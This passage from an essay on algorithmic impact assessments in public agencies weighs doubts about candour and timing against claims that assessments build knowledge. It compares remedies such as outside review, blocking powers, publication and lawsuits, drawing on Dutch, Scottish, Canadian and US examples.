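In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Andrew Selbst has doubts about early assessment because it relies on people to be candid about risks when they may have reasons not to be. An honest description of a risk could help someone sue later. An organisation will therefore tend to interpret the duty to assess in whatever way disrupts its plans least, for example by giving the form to a compliance office once the design is finished.

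Selbst's argument is mainly about companies. A benefits agency has no profits to protect, but it faces pressure from savings targets, launch dates and a minister who dislikes bad news. Selbst still sees value in incomplete assessments, because they can show regulators what organisations test and which safeguards they consider practical.

Defenders of AIAs reply that doing them also builds knowledge inside an agency. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends a "FRAIA community" in which public bodies share what they learn, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. A second municipality could then start from the first one's findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on work with the NHS AI Lab to argue that AIAs help organisations put principles into practice. Both organisations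 promote such assessments, but the classroom results give their argument some support.

Evidence on older kinds of assessment suggests that governments often learn from them too late. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, covers strategic environmental assessments, which examine government plans and programmes, and regulatory assessments, which examine proposed rules. Researchers found that officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start regulatory assessments late. In the Netherlands, the OECD found that regulatory assessments left little room to consider alternatives, and another study said the timing of strategic environmental assessments needed improvement. The review concludes that officials often do the minimum and that assessments often miss their aims, although it notes that much of this literature comes from academic journals,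 which are more critical.

The Scottish Government review also cites a 2007 classification by the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, in which a health impact assessment can change a decision, make officials more aware without changing it, support a choice they had already made, or achieve nothing. Greater awareness is a fair argument for AIAs, but it does not help a household facing a mistaken check until the agency changes its practice.

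### Which remedies would help?

| Remedy | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Finds wrong or missing answers before launch | The agency may choose the reviewers and ignore them |
| Power to block | Makes a bad result costly for the agency | May delay useful systems; whoever holds it may face political pressure |
| Duty to publish | Gives claimants, journalists and researchers evidence | Officials may write vaguely, and few people may read the result |
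| Right to sue | Lets people challenge an agency that skipped or botched the work | Slow and expensive; a court may order only a better document |

Under US environmental law, a court can hold up a project if the agency's environmental study is inadequate. But in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law forbids uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones, so an agency can redo the study properly and go ahead. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a study should cover. The threat of a lawsuit also encourages agencies to protect themselves by writing very long documents.

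When a statute creates a duty, claimants can enforce it in court, as happened in *Bridges* under the Equality Act. Canada's Directive and OMB's memorandum give the public no comparable right.

These remedies work better together. An agency can ignore a reviewer who cannot block a system. An official who sees only the project team's own answers may approve a bad system despite having the power to block it. Claimants can hardly sue over an assessment they have never seen. The most effective combination would probably be a reviewer the agency does not choose, a decision-maker outside the project team, and a right to go to court if the agency skips the assessment.

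The easiest first step would be for Canadian departments to publish both versions of the questionnaire, with a list of what changed in between and why. Researchers could then count how many systems departments redesigned during the process, and ask about the projects that never reached a second version. But officials might write their first answers more cautiously if they knew the answers would become public, which would make some changes harder to detect.
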